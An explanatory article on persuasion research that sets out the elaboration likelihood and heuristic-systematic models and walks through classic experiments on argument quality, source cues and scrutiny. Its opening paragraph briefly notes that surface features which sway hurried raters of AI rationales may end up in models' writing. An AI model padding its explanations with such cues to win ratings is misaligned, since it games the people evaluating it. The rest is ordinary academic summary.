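# When strong arguments persuade and when surface cues do: the elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models

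## What the experiments measure: strong arguments, cues and careful thinking

In social psychology, persuasion is a change in someone's attitude that a message brings about. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, but by the 1970s they had many experiments and very few general rules. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) recount in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that an expert speaker won people over in some studies, made no difference in others and put listeners off in a few. Around 1980 psychologists developed two theories to explain such results, the elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model. Both address when people respond to the quality of a message's arguments and when they respond to surface features, such as who is speaking or how long the text is. The same question arises when a rater, someone who scores or compares the outputs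 of AI models, has a few minutes to judge a long rationale, the explanation a model gives in support of its answer. Developers use these judgments to train and test their models, so a feature that sways hurried raters may end up in the models' writing.

In this research, an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, such as an issue, an object, a proposal or another person. Researchers usually measure attitudes with rating scales that run, for example, from "harmful" to "beneficial." Persuasion means a change in those ratings, not necessarily toward the truth. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, but add that each person judges correctness by their own standard.

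Elaboration, or scrutiny, is careful thinking about the arguments in a message in light of what one already knows. It comes in degrees, and Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the two ends of the range with a Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax increase. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, reworks his own taxes under the new system and lists the pros and cons. Another favors the plan because she finds the Secretary credible. For her, the Secretary's credibility is a peripheral cue, a feature that can change an attitude without any scrutiny of the arguments. An attractive speaker or a long list of reasons that nobody reads closely can work in the same way. Relying on a cue is often sensible, since experts do tend to know more than other people, and scrutiny doesn't guarantee a right answer.

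### How researchers make a strong message and a weak one

The fourth term, argument quality, is the most likely to mislead newcomers, because in these experiments it describes how readers react. Researchers write a pool of arguments for a proposal, then ask pretest readers to think about them and report their thoughts. Arguments that provoke mostly favorable thoughts go into the "strong" message, and those that provoke mostly unfavorable thoughts go into the "weak" one. Researchers don't have to check whether the claims are true, and Petty and Cacioppo acknowledge that they may have to make up the evidence. The pretest shows that people who think about the messages respond more favorably to one than the other, but not why. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe has objected that this method makes one of the theory's main predictions true by definition.

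Many studies have used the same set of messages, all in favor of requiring university seniors to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before they graduate. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) analyzes eighteen arguments from this set and reprints one of the strong ones in full. According to this argument, a five-year study by a national scholarship board found that undergraduates' grade point average rose by 31 percent after Duke University introduced the exam, while grades at comparable schools without the exam rose by only 8 percent. The stated conclusion is that the exam seems to make students work harder and faculty teach better. Another strong argument is that graduates would get higher starting salaries. One weak argument is that the exam would bring more parental support, and another is that it would make students more anxious, which is presented as a benefit.

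A reader who thinks about these claims even briefly will sort them correctly, while one who is only half paying attention will notice only that the speaker has given reasons.

### Thought listing

Pretests of this kind depend on a technique called thought listing, an early version of which appears in Greenwald (1968), *Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change*. Most researchers at the time assumed that a message persuades people to the extent that they learn and remember it, but the evidence for this was surprisingly poor. Greenwald suggested that people mainly rehearse and learn their own reactions, which come from relating the message to what they already know and feel, and that these thoughts push their attitude one way or the other.

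To get at those thoughts, he and his student Dallas Cullen had undergraduates at Ohio State University read a message of about 250 words. It contained twelve arguments that college should prepare students for specific careers. The students then listed every thought they considered pertinent to forming an opinion on the issue, one idea to an entry. Afterwards they went back over the list and marked which side each thought favored, and how strongly, from 1 (slightly) to 3 (very). Greenwald combined the marks into an index:

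index = (sum of marks for the message's side − sum of marks for the other side) ÷ sum of all marks

The index runs from −1 to +1. A student who lists two thoughts supporting the message, marked 3 and 2, and one opposing it, marked 1, scores (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about .67. Later researchers have mostly used a simpler version, coding each thought as positive, negative or neutral and then summing or averaging the codes.

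Most of the thoughts that Cullen's readers listed were their own, neither taken nor adapted from the message, although they had just read a dozen arguments they could have copied. A second experiment, by Robert Love, tested whether persuasion depends on readers' own thoughts or on their memory of the message. Sixty-eight students read a message with three main points, about either statehood for Puerto Rico or the popular election of the Secretary of State, and wrote a one-sentence reaction to each point. Love measured their opinions and their memory of the message immediately and again a week later. After statistical adjustment for the students' prior opinions, the favorability of their written reactions correlated with later opinion at .52 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Recall of the message's points correlated with opinion at .03. The sample was small, and Greenwald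 conceded that asking people to write reactions encourages them to have some. The correlation also cannot establish that the thoughts caused the opinions. Still, the difference between the two correlations is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion depends on remembering the message.

People asked to list their thoughts can forget some or keep back those that are socially awkward, and the request can prompt thoughts they didn't have while reading. Writing thoughts down while reading may change how they read. Huang and Hutchinson (2008), in *Counting Every Thought*, reviewed these problems and tried a different method with magazine advertisements. They showed viewers a specific thought, such as "The Fiat SUV is fast," asked whether it had crossed their minds during the ad, and recorded the answer, the time it took and the viewer's confidence in it. These measures could outperform thought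 listing when people were unwilling or unable to report a thought. But Huang and Hutchinson also acknowledge that comparing the number of favorable and unfavorable thoughts people list reliably predicts their attitudes, which is why thought listing remained the standard tool.

During the 1970s, researchers in this line of work, known as cognitive response research, began to study when people's thoughts matter most. In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo reported that thoughts about a message were more closely tied to agreement with it when the issue was personally important to the reader. That finding does not explain what persuades people who are not thinking much.

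### One experiment in full

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested both halves at once. As a cover story, they told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reevaluating its academic programs and that the new chancellor had asked various people and groups for policy statements. The psychology department was supposedly helping to rate recordings of these statements for broadcast quality. Each student listened to one recording over headphones in a cubicle. In every recording, the same man argued that seniors should have to take a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating, a position chosen because it ran against the students' own views.

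Petty and colleagues varied three things, each in two versions, which gives a 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight conditions and about eighteen students in each:

- **Personal relevance.** Half the students read that the chancellor wanted changes for the following year, which would affect them. The other half read that the changes would take effect in ten years.
- **Source expertise.** The report behind the recording came either from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under the chairmanship of a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
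- **Argument quality.** The speaker gave either eight strong arguments, heavy on statistics and data, or eight weak ones that leaned on quotations, opinion and examples. (In one of the weak ones, a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now held a prestigious academic position.)

After the recording, the students gave their own opinion of the exam, on the pretext that it might affect their ratings of the tape. They rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good/bad and foolish/wise, and their agreement with the proposal on an eleven-point scale. Petty and colleagues standardized the two measures and averaged them, so 0 is the average attitude and positive scores are more favorable than average.

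The students also answered questions, again on eleven-point scales, that checked whether they had noticed the three differences. They rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 on average and the weak ones at 4.5. Students in the next-year condition rated the likelihood that the exam would arrive during their own time at Missouri at 5.5, against 2.7 in the ten-year condition. The issue was therefore more relevant to the first group, though even they were far from certain that the exam would affect them. The expertise manipulation produced the smallest difference. Students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when the report was attributed to the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when it was attributed to the high-school class. The quality of the arguments had a bigger effect on that rating (7.6 for strong, 4.9 for weak), so students apparently judged the author's expertise partly by the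 arguments they heard.

The average attitudes in the eight conditions were as follows.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | .64 | .40 |
| Strong arguments, non-expert source | .61 | −.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −.38 | .25 |
| Weak arguments, non-expert source | −.58 | −.64 |

Averaged over all students, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, and the expert was more persuasive than the high-school class. These averages don't show the interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. To see it, we can work out the effect of argument strength separately for each level of relevance. Among students who expected the exam next year, the two strong-argument conditions average about .63 and the two weak-argument conditions −.48, a gap of 1.1. Among students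 who expected it in ten years, the averages are .14 and −.20, a gap of about a third of a point. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps. If relevance didn't affect how much the arguments counted, the gaps would be roughly equal, and the lines for strong and weak arguments on a graph would be roughly parallel.

The effect of the source followed the opposite pattern. The expert's advantage over the high-school class was only about .1 among students facing the exam next year, but about .7 among those facing it in ten years. Students' attitudes followed the quality of the arguments when the exam was close and the source of the report when it was remote.

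A statistical test helps judge whether a difference between gaps is more than luck. An F value compares the size of an effect with the variation among people in the same condition, and a larger F is harder to attribute to chance. In an experiment of this size, F has to reach about 3.9 to pass the conventional threshold, which means that chance alone would produce a value that large less than 5 percent of the time. The interaction of relevance and argument quality had an F of 6.05, clearly above the threshold, while the interaction of relevance and expertise had an F of 3.92, barely above it. The evidence here is therefore weaker for the claim that cues gain influence when an issue is remote than for the claim that arguments gain influence when it is close.

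Among students told the exam was ten years away, the expert source had a statistically significant advantage only when the arguments were weak (.25 against −.64). With strong arguments the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Petty and colleagues also had a comparison group of eighteen students who gave their opinions on the exam without hearing any message, and who averaged −.18. (They collected these data about two years later, at the journal reviewers' suggestion.) Only two of the eight conditions were significantly above that baseline, both with strong arguments about an exam due next year. So among the ten-year students, the expert source produced more agreement than the non-expert source, but not significantly more than hearing no message at all.

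Both messages were the same length and had eight arguments each. The year before, Chaiken (1980) had varied the number of arguments and found that it mattered more when people were highly involved. But the number can itself be a cue, because a listener who evaluates none of the arguments can still notice that there are many and side with the longer list. Petty and colleagues therefore fixed the number, reasoning that the strong message could then persuade more than the weak one only if students took in what the arguments claimed. This control is imperfect, since a listener might also be impressed by the mere presence of statistics. Nearly all later experiments follow the same logic. Researchers take a wider gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments to mean that people thought more about the content.

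The gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments is only an indirect measure of careful thinking, but memory for the arguments is a poor substitute. Petty and colleagues gave the students four minutes to write down the arguments they could recall. Students remembered more of the strong arguments than of the weak ones (4.2 against 3.2 out of eight), but those who expected the exam next year remembered no more than those who expected it in ten years. Within the conditions, how much students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed (the correlations were .05 for the strong message and −.09 for the weak one), much as in Love's experiment. Only pretest readers had reported their thoughts, so Petty and colleagues had to infer from the wider gap in agreement that the 145 students thought harder when the exam was close.

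## The elaboration likelihood model

The elaboration likelihood model began as an attempt to explain why some changes in attitude outlast others. In the late 1970s Petty and Cacioppo reviewed the research on that question and concluded that it described two routes to persuasion. People on the central route change their attitude because they have scrutinized the arguments. People on the peripheral route respond to a cue, such as an expert's name, and the arguments themselves do little. Changes made by the central route seemed to last longer. By 1986, in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo had developed this idea into seven postulates. In plain words:

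1. People want to hold correct attitudes.
2. How much they scrutinize a message, and in what way, varies with the person and the situation.
3. A variable, meaning any feature of the message, speaker, audience or setting, can affect attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing how much people think or which way their thoughts run.
4. Some variables raise or lower scrutiny in a fairly objective way, so that the strengths of good arguments and the flaws of bad ones become easier or harder to see.
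5. Other variables bias scrutiny, so that favorable thoughts (or unfavorable ones) come more readily.
6. As scrutiny falls, cues matter relatively more. As it rises, they matter relatively less.
7. Attitude changes that come mostly from scrutiny last longer, predict behavior better and withstand opposing messages better than changes that come mostly from cues.

The model is named for elaboration likelihood, which is how likely a person is to scrutinize a message, given their motivation and ability.

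### From message to attitude

Petty and Cacioppo drew the process as a flow chart. Suppose a tenant finds a leaflet in her mailbox that argues for a cap on rents. The first step is whether she is motivated to think about it, and the second is whether she is able to. If she is both, the next step is whether her thoughts about the arguments are mostly favorable, mostly unfavorable or neither. For her attitude to change, she must also store the new thoughts in memory, or they must come to mind more easily than her old ones. If so, her attitude moves in the direction of her thoughts, and she has taken the central route.

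If the process fails at any of these steps, a cue such as a respected name at the bottom of the leaflet may still shift her attitude for a while. Without a cue, she keeps the attitude she had. Even a motivated and capable reader can therefore end up relying on a cue if the arguments leave her with no clear view.

Scrutinizing an argument takes both motivation and ability. A tenant who could follow every clause but is about to move abroad will probably not bother. One who cares a great deal but can't make sense of the legal language will think it through as far as she can, and may then have to rely on who signed the leaflet. In Petty and Cacioppo's account, motivation acts through a person's fairly conscious goals, while a noisy room, an obscure text or a lack of background knowledge can limit scrutiny whatever the person intends. Either tenant can still take the central route later, if the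 first begins to care or the second has the terms explained to her.

The peripheral route can involve thought. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and she weighs each option against what she knows about the subject. The other hasn't, so he reasons that "a" is rarely the right answer, or that he has already marked "c" twice in a row. He may be thinking hard, but about test-taking rather than the question. Similarly, a listener might work out that a speaker is arguing against her own interests and must therefore be sincere. That inference takes some effort, but it is peripheral because the listener hasn't evaluated the arguments.

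Careful thinking can be biased. A couple choosing their first mortgage are likely to weigh the offers fairly because they want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it. Parents judging whether their child is a delinquent may think just as long but less fairly, because one of the answers is threatening.

Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum that runs from no thought about the arguments to full elaboration of every one of them, and they use the two routes as names for its prototypical ends. Between these ends, arguments and cues can both have some influence. This leaves it unclear whether the routes differ in kind or only in degree. A critical review, *The elaboration likelihood model*, lists questions about the continuum among the main issues with the theory, and a rival account, the unimodel, drops the two routes.

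### The razor experiment

The postulate about arguments and cues is the easiest to test, and Petty and Cacioppo first tested it on advertising in 1980, using a shampoo. As they expected, the quality of the arguments mattered more to people who thought the shampoo would be sold locally. They also expected the endorsers' attractiveness to matter more to everyone else, but it mattered equally to both groups. They later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked. For their next attempt, they needed a cue that people wouldn't take for evidence, and pretesting suggested that most people considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a disposable razor.

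In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) had 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri page through a booklet of twelve magazine ads at their own pace. The sixth ad was for Edge, a fictitious razor. Half the students had read that they could choose a brand of disposable razor to take home afterwards and that Edge would soon be on sale in their area. The other half expected to choose a brand of toothpaste and had read that the company was testing Edge only on the East Coast.

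The strong version of the ad gave five reasons to buy the razor, one of them a test in which Edge gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version also gave five, including "Can only be used once but will be memorable." Photographs next to the text showed either two well-known athletes, a golfer and a tennis player, or two ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California. Two versions of each feature again made eight conditions, this time with twenty students in each. The students rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4, and Petty and colleagues averaged the ratings.

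| Arguments and endorsers | Choosing a razor | Choosing toothpaste |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, athletes | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Strong arguments, ordinary people | 1.98 | .96 |
| Weak arguments, athletes | −1.36 | 1.21 |
| Weak arguments, ordinary people | −1.10 | −.12 |

Students who were about to choose a razor rated Edge about 3.1 points higher after strong arguments than after weak ones. Among those choosing toothpaste, the gap was about .9. Athlete endorsers raised the toothpaste group's ratings by about 1.1 points, while the razor group liked Edge slightly less with them. Relevance interacted significantly with both argument strength (F = 18.47) and endorsers (F = 5.94). The evidence for the endorser cue was again weaker than the evidence for arguments, but clearer than in the exam experiment.

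A reviewer of the paper suggested that the booklet had overloaded the students, so that those who attended to the arguments had no capacity left for the endorsers. Petty and colleagues replied that the students had set their own pace. They also pointed out that the razor group recognized and liked the athletes as much as the toothpaste group did. The razor group had therefore noticed the athletes, but this didn't affect their opinion of the razor.

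Several other results fit the simple story less well. The toothpaste group responded to the arguments almost as much as to the athletes (F was 5.40 for the arguments and 5.96 for the endorsers). The postulate allows for this because it concerns only the relative importance of the two, but summaries of this research often don't. Briñol and Petty (2015), in *Elaboration and Validation Processes*, write that argument quality had no effect at all in the earlier exam experiment on students who thought the exam was ten years off, but it did affect the toothpaste group in the razor experiment.

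Strong arguments raised average purchase intention from 1.68 to 2.23 on a four-point scale, with a larger effect in the razor group, but the athletes had no significant effect in either group. Petty and colleagues took this as support for the claim that attitudes formed by the peripheral route predict behavior less well. Attitudes and intentions correlated more closely in the razor group (.59) than in the toothpaste group (.36), although the difference fell just short of significance. In the toothpaste group, 70 percent of students who saw the athletes could pick out the brand name from a list, compared with 85 percent of those who did not. In the razor group, the athletes raised the share from 77 to 87 percent.

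Most awkwardly, the thoughts the students listed showed no difference in scrutiny. They averaged only 1.18 thoughts about the razor, and neither relevance nor any other factor affected the lists. Petty and colleagues suggested that the thoughts were measured too late, after all twelve ads. That is plausible, but then the evidence that one group thought harder is again the wider gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments.

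### How long the change lasts

Petty and Cacioppo originally asked why some attitude changes last, and their answer is that scrutinizing a message makes people rehearse what they know about the issue. A person who evaluates eight arguments consults that knowledge eight times, which strengthens the links within it and makes the attitude easier to recall. Responding to a cue requires consulting it once or not at all. People may also be aware of having thought hard about an issue, which makes them more confident and slower to give way. The model therefore predicts that when the same message produces changes of the same size, those based on scrutiny will last longer. Petty and Cacioppo accept that a cue can also produce a lasting attitude if people see it often enough, as they do in political posters and repeated advertisements.

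A large change in attitude may outlast a small one simply because it has further to fade. A fair test of whether careful thought makes change last longer therefore needs a careful group and a careless group whose attitudes have moved equally far. Briñol and Petty describe a set of studies that met this condition, which they conducted with Cárdaba and Horcajo in 2013. Participants read either compelling arguments in favor of a minority group or a control message, and the researchers varied their motivation and ability to think about it. Prejudice fell both among those who thought a lot and among those who thought little. But even when the two groups ended up with equivalent attitudes, the reductions that came from more thought lasted longer and stood up better to a later attack. Briñol and Petty also cite a 1992 study by Haugtvedt and Petty as showing the same pattern.

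Much of this evidence comes from the researchers who developed the model and their collaborators. It also concerns how durable beliefs are, not whether they are accurate. If a well-made but false argument persuades a careful reader, the model predicts that the false belief will be harder to change than one a careless reader picked up from a cue.

### One variable in several roles

The postulate that causes the most confusion is that the same variable can play different roles, so the model has no fixed list of arguments and cues. In the shampoo and razor ads, an attractive endorser was probably evidence for the shampoo, while a famous endorser was a cue for the razor. In the 1986 version of the model, a variable can act as an argument, act as a cue, change how much people think, or push their thoughts in one direction. Later research added a fifth role, in which a variable changes how confident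 people are in thoughts they already have, for example when they learn only after reading a message that its source was an expert.

A variable's role depends largely on how much people are already thinking about the message. When they aren't thinking much, it can do little except serve as a cue. When they are thinking carefully, it can serve as an argument, bias their thoughts or affect their confidence in those thoughts. In between, when people haven't decided whether a message is worth their time, it can determine whether they think carefully about it. Researchers have studied one variable, how confident a speaker sounds, at all three levels.

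Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019), in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, tested how intonation affects persuasion under high and low scrutiny. In their first experiment, 394 people heard a recording about the benefits of phosphate-based laundry detergent. The researchers had digitally altered the voice so that its pitch either fell at the ends of sentences, which sounds sure, or rose, which sounds like a question. They also used personal relevance and distraction to make motivation and ability both high for some listeners and both low for others. The falling voice was more persuasive at both levels. When scrutiny was low, it changed listeners' attitudes without making their thoughts more favorable, as a cue would. When scrutiny was high, it made their thoughts more favorable, and their attitudes followed.

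To study the middle level of elaboration, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) left it unclear whether the topic would affect their listeners. In the first of three experiments, 277 students at a university in Madrid heard a case for a tax on junk food and learned only that "some provinces in Spain" were considering one. The speaker's pitch rose or fell on the last word of about half his sentences. On average, the falling voice was no more persuasive than the rising one, but it increased the effect of argument quality. Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by .82 on a seven-point scale with the falling voice, and by only .21, which was not significant, with the rising voice. The falling voice sounded confident, which apparently convinced listeners that the message deserved their attention, and closer attention makes only strong arguments more persuasive.

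The second experiment, in which 321 Canadian students heard arguments for a plan to let students work off their tuition, gave a clearer result. The falling voice raised agreement by .38 when the arguments were strong and lowered it by .47 when they were weak. The students also listed their thoughts, and 76 percent of these were relevant to the message after the falling voice, compared with 67 percent after the rising voice. The favorability of their thoughts also predicted their attitudes better after the falling voice. These two measures strengthen the evidence of extra scrutiny provided by the gap between strong and weak arguments. In the third experiment, with 447 British online workers, the effect appeared when the pitch changed in 75 percent of sentences but not in 25 percent.

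One reason for caution is that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues didn't preregister any of the experiments, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their predictions and analyses in advance. Another is that the crucial interaction in the first experiment only just passed the 5 percent threshold (p = .042). It was not significant in an unpublished fourth study they also report, although it remained significant when they pooled all four.

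### Can any result count against the model?

Because the model allows a variable so many roles, a critic can reasonably ask what it rules out. If a confident speaker persuades people, confidence can be classed as a cue. If the speaker persuades them only when the arguments are good, confidence can be said to have prompted scrutiny, and if the speaker puts them off, the explanation can be that the arguments were weak and the listeners attentive. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues add that listeners might find a confident tone domineering and resist it. The student reference site Simply Psychology, in its article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, lists among the standard criticisms that the model's flexibility makes it hard to falsify. The shampoo study supports this criticism, because attractive endorsers had an effect the model had not predicted, and Petty and Cacioppo reclassified them as an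 argument after seeing the data.

The reply is that the model makes definite predictions once researchers know how much people are scrutinizing the message, and that they have to establish this independently of the effect they want to explain. They can set the level in advance, for instance by making the topic relevant or distracting the listeners. They can also measure it, by looking at how much argument quality matters, how many of the listed thoughts concern the message and how closely those thoughts predict attitudes. For a confident speaker whom listeners hear from the start, the predictions then look like this:

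| Scrutiny | Expected effect of a confident speaker | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Attitudes improve without a change in thoughts | No improvement, or an improvement only where thoughts become more favorable |
| Moderate | People think more about the arguments | The gap between strong and weak arguments does not widen |
| High | Thoughts become more favorable, and attitudes follow | Thoughts are no more favorable than with a hesitant speaker |

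When people think hard about a message, the same variable can still play several roles, and timing can help distinguish some of them. In a 2007 study that Briñol and Petty describe, a credible source made people more confident in their own thoughts only if they were thinking hard and learned about the source after the message. When they learned about it beforehand, credibility worked in other ways. Pretests can help distinguish arguments from cues. Before running their razor experiment, Petty and colleagues checked that fame was irrelevant to the razor's merits. That turned an after-the-fact explanation of the shampoo result into a prediction that could have failed.

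This answers the charge for experiments that fix the level of scrutiny first. It is much weaker for the middle of the continuum, which has no units or agreed boundaries. If the falling voice had acted as a simple cue in Madrid, a defender could have said that the vague wording about provinces had left scrutiny low instead of moderate, and only a separate measure of scrutiny could have settled the matter. The reply also doesn't help explain why an audience was persuaded if nobody recorded how hard its members were thinking. Several explanations then fit the model, with no way to choose between them.

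## The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model from her doctoral research at the University of Massachusetts in the 1970s, independently of Petty and Cacioppo. Like them, she distinguished careful thinking about a message from quicker ways of judging it. Her model explains more specifically than theirs why a cue such as an expert's name persuades people and how people decide they have thought enough.

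Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, trace part of the idea to Shelley Taylor's dissertation. Taylor showed women pictures of three men and gave some of the women false physiological readings, which suggested they strongly preferred one of the three. Women who didn't expect to meet any of the men relied on the readings when rating the men's attractiveness. Those who expected to meet one of them a few weeks later ignored the readings, and there was some evidence that they looked at the pictures longer and more critically. Chaiken thought people might treat persuasive messages the same way.

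Chaiken used the term "systematic processing" for the effortful evaluation of content. In heuristic processing, a person notices a cue and applies a simple learned rule to it, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness."

### Rules stored in memory

People learn these rules from experience, for instance by finding that experts are usually right. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people may learn that "length implies strength" in the same way, if the compelling messages they have met have usually been longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

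A heuristic is a piece of stored knowledge, so like other stored knowledge, it can be used only if it is available, accessible and applicable. It is available if the person has learned it, and accessible if it comes to mind at that moment, perhaps because something has just activated it. Whether it is applicable depends on whether the person considers it a reliable guide to the judgment at hand. Chaiken and Ledgerwood give the example of a voter who thinks equally well of Greenpeace and the National Basketball Association. On an environmental issue, an endorsement from Greenpeace may raise her confidence a lot and one from the NBA hardly at all. People sometimes apply a heuristic deliberately, but it can also affect their judgment without their noticing.

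### How much thinking is enough

In Chaiken's model, people prefer to reach a judgment with as little effort as they can. This least effort principle alone would mean that people always rely on heuristics, but the sufficiency principle explains why they sometimes do more. In any situation a person wants a certain degree of confidence in their judgment, which Chaiken and her colleagues call the sufficiency threshold. If the person's actual confidence is lower, they try to close the gap, starting with the means that take the least effort. They begin systematic processing when heuristics leave part of the gap open, and they continue until they have closed it or run out of time or ability.

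As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we could score confidence from 0 to 100. Daniel, who has to vote on a proposal to replace the boiler in his apartment building, starts at 30. An engineer has endorsed the proposal, and such an endorsement normally adds 25 points. Each argument Daniel reads and checks adds another 8.

| Daniel's situation | Confidence he wants | Confidence after noting the endorsement | Remaining gap |
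|---|---|---|---|
| He votes by secret ballot | 50 | 55 | None |
| He must defend his vote at a residents' meeting | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| He votes by secret ballot, but learns that the engineer works for the boiler company | 50 | 35 | 15 |

Daniel never opens the proposal when the vote is an ordinary secret ballot. Before the residents' meeting he checks four arguments, because three would leave his confidence at 79. If he learns about the engineer's employer, he checks two. He reads more in the second case because the meeting raises the confidence he wants, and more in the third because learning about the employer lowers the confidence he already has.

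The threshold concerns how sure people feel, so someone who trusts a bad source can stop thinking early and be wrong. Real confidence doesn't come in points, and the model doesn't specify how much confidence an endorsement adds. Researchers therefore test the idea by changing how confident people want to be or how confident they feel, and checking whether they think more.

### Chaiken's first experiments

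In her first test of the model, *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*, Chaiken (1980) proposed that people weigh the effort of reading closely against the risk of accepting a bad conclusion or rejecting a good one. She therefore expected them to read closely when a judgment has consequences. She had not yet formulated the threshold.

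In her first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them the opposite. He then gave either two or six arguments for one of two positions: that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to trimesters. Chaiken varied involvement by telling students that they would return to discuss either the topic of the interview or a different one. She analyzed data from 183 of the 207 students she recruited, excluding the others mostly because she couldn't reach them for a follow-up. The table shows how far each group moved toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

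| Administrator and number of arguments | Expected to discuss his topic | Expected to discuss another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Likable, six arguments | 2.79 | 3.16 |
| Likable, two arguments | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| Unlikable, six arguments | 3.28 | 1.41 |
| Unlikable, two arguments | .48 | .95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the administrator's topic, six arguments moved opinions significantly further than two did, by about 1.7 points, and his likability had no significant effect. Among the other students, the likable administrator moved opinions significantly further than the unlikable one, by about 1.4 points, and the number of arguments had no significant effect.

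These results fit the predicted pattern but don't establish that the groups differ, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. The interactions test that difference directly, and neither came close to the 5 percent threshold (p = .24 for arguments and .25 for likability). Chaiken reported this and called the differences statistically weak, but Chaiken and Ledgerwood's later summary of the experiment leaves out this caveat.

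Other measures support her account better. The experimenter secretly timed the students, and those who expected to discuss the topic spent longer on the interview than those who expected to discuss something else. They also recalled more arguments (2.40 against 1.98), whereas recall in the exam experiment didn't depend on relevance. The number of favorable thoughts they listed about the message correlated with their opinion change at .41, compared with .20 in the other group. When an experimenter telephoned about ten days later, posing as a campus pollster, the students who had expected to discuss the topic had hardly changed their opinions. In the other group, the likable administrator's influence had fallen from 2.59 to 1.65.

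Chaiken's second experiment tested likability against the number of arguments. Eighty students at the University of Toronto read a case for trimesters that consisted of either one argument from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one. Some learned that the change might come in 1981, others that it might come in 1985. The 1985 group moved 4.68 points after one argument from the likable administrator and 2.18 after five from the unlikable one. The 1981 group, who were more involved, moved 2.78 and 3.73. This time the interaction was significant (F = 4.30), but the advantage of five arguments in the 1981 group was not.

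The evidence that people had used a rule was weaker. Students rated the likable administrator in the first experiment as more expert and sincere as well as more attractive, and it was his perceived expertise that predicted opinion change among the less involved. Chaiken concluded that if they applied a rule, it was probably about expertise rather than liking. In the second experiment she asked students how often they agreed with people they liked, and the answers matched her predictions only in part. She conceded that she had documented systematic processing better than heuristic processing. The number of arguments, which she treated as content, can also serve as a cue.

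### When rules and arguments combine

Reading the arguments doesn't erase what a person has already inferred from a cue. Chaiken and her colleagues proposed three ways in which heuristic and systematic processing can combine:

- **Additivity.** If Daniel trusts the engineer and also finds the arguments for the new boiler sound, both raise his opinion of the proposal.
- **Attenuation.** If he finds that the savings don't add up, what he has learned from the arguments can outweigh the endorsement.
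- **Bias.** If the proposal is vague about maintenance costs, his trust in the engineer may lead him to assume that they are low.

Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991) studied what happens when a cue and the arguments point in opposite directions. Participants read a persuasive message along with information about other people's opinions, which either agreed with the message or contradicted it. In the first experiment, participants who believed their task was important processed the message systematically in both cases. Those who believed it was unimportant did so only when the message contradicted the consensus, and otherwise relied mainly on the consensus heuristic. In the second experiment, all participants believed the task was unimportant. Participants' attitudes generally matched these differences in processing and supported both additivity and attenuation.

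The sufficiency principle explains this result well. When a message contradicts the consensus, people trust the rule "consensus implies correctness" less, so their confidence falls below even a modest threshold. People with little at stake may therefore start to read closely. But Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) contrast Maheswaran and Chaiken's finding with evidence that people process a message less when its source takes an unexpected position. These results may be compatible, since a politician who argues against her own party can seem especially sincere, which would raise a listener's confidence.

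Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic Processing Can Bias Systematic Processing*, tested all three combinations in one experiment. Participants read a description of a fictitious telephone answering machine, the XT-100. Some learned that they were among a small number of respondents, that their opinions would carry great weight and that the machine would go on sale in their area. Others learned that they belonged to a large group whose individual opinions didn't matter, and that the machine would go on sale elsewhere. The researchers attributed the description either to *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or to a promotional pamphlet by the discount store Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture of the two, giving twelve conditions.

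| Task importance | Arguments | What determined attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Strong, weak or mixed | The source's credibility alone |
| High | Clearly strong or weak, contradicting the source's credibility | The arguments alone (attenuation) |
| High | Clearly strong or weak, matching the source's credibility | Both, independently (additivity) |
| High | Mixed | Both, and the source also affected how people thought about the arguments (bias) |

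The result for mixed arguments is the most important because it shows that careful thinking does not always remove the source's influence. These participants were motivated and thought about the description, but their thoughts were more favorable if they believed the text came from *Consumer Reports*. Readers could use clear arguments to correct a misleading impression of the source, but they had to interpret ambiguous arguments, and the source influenced their interpretation.

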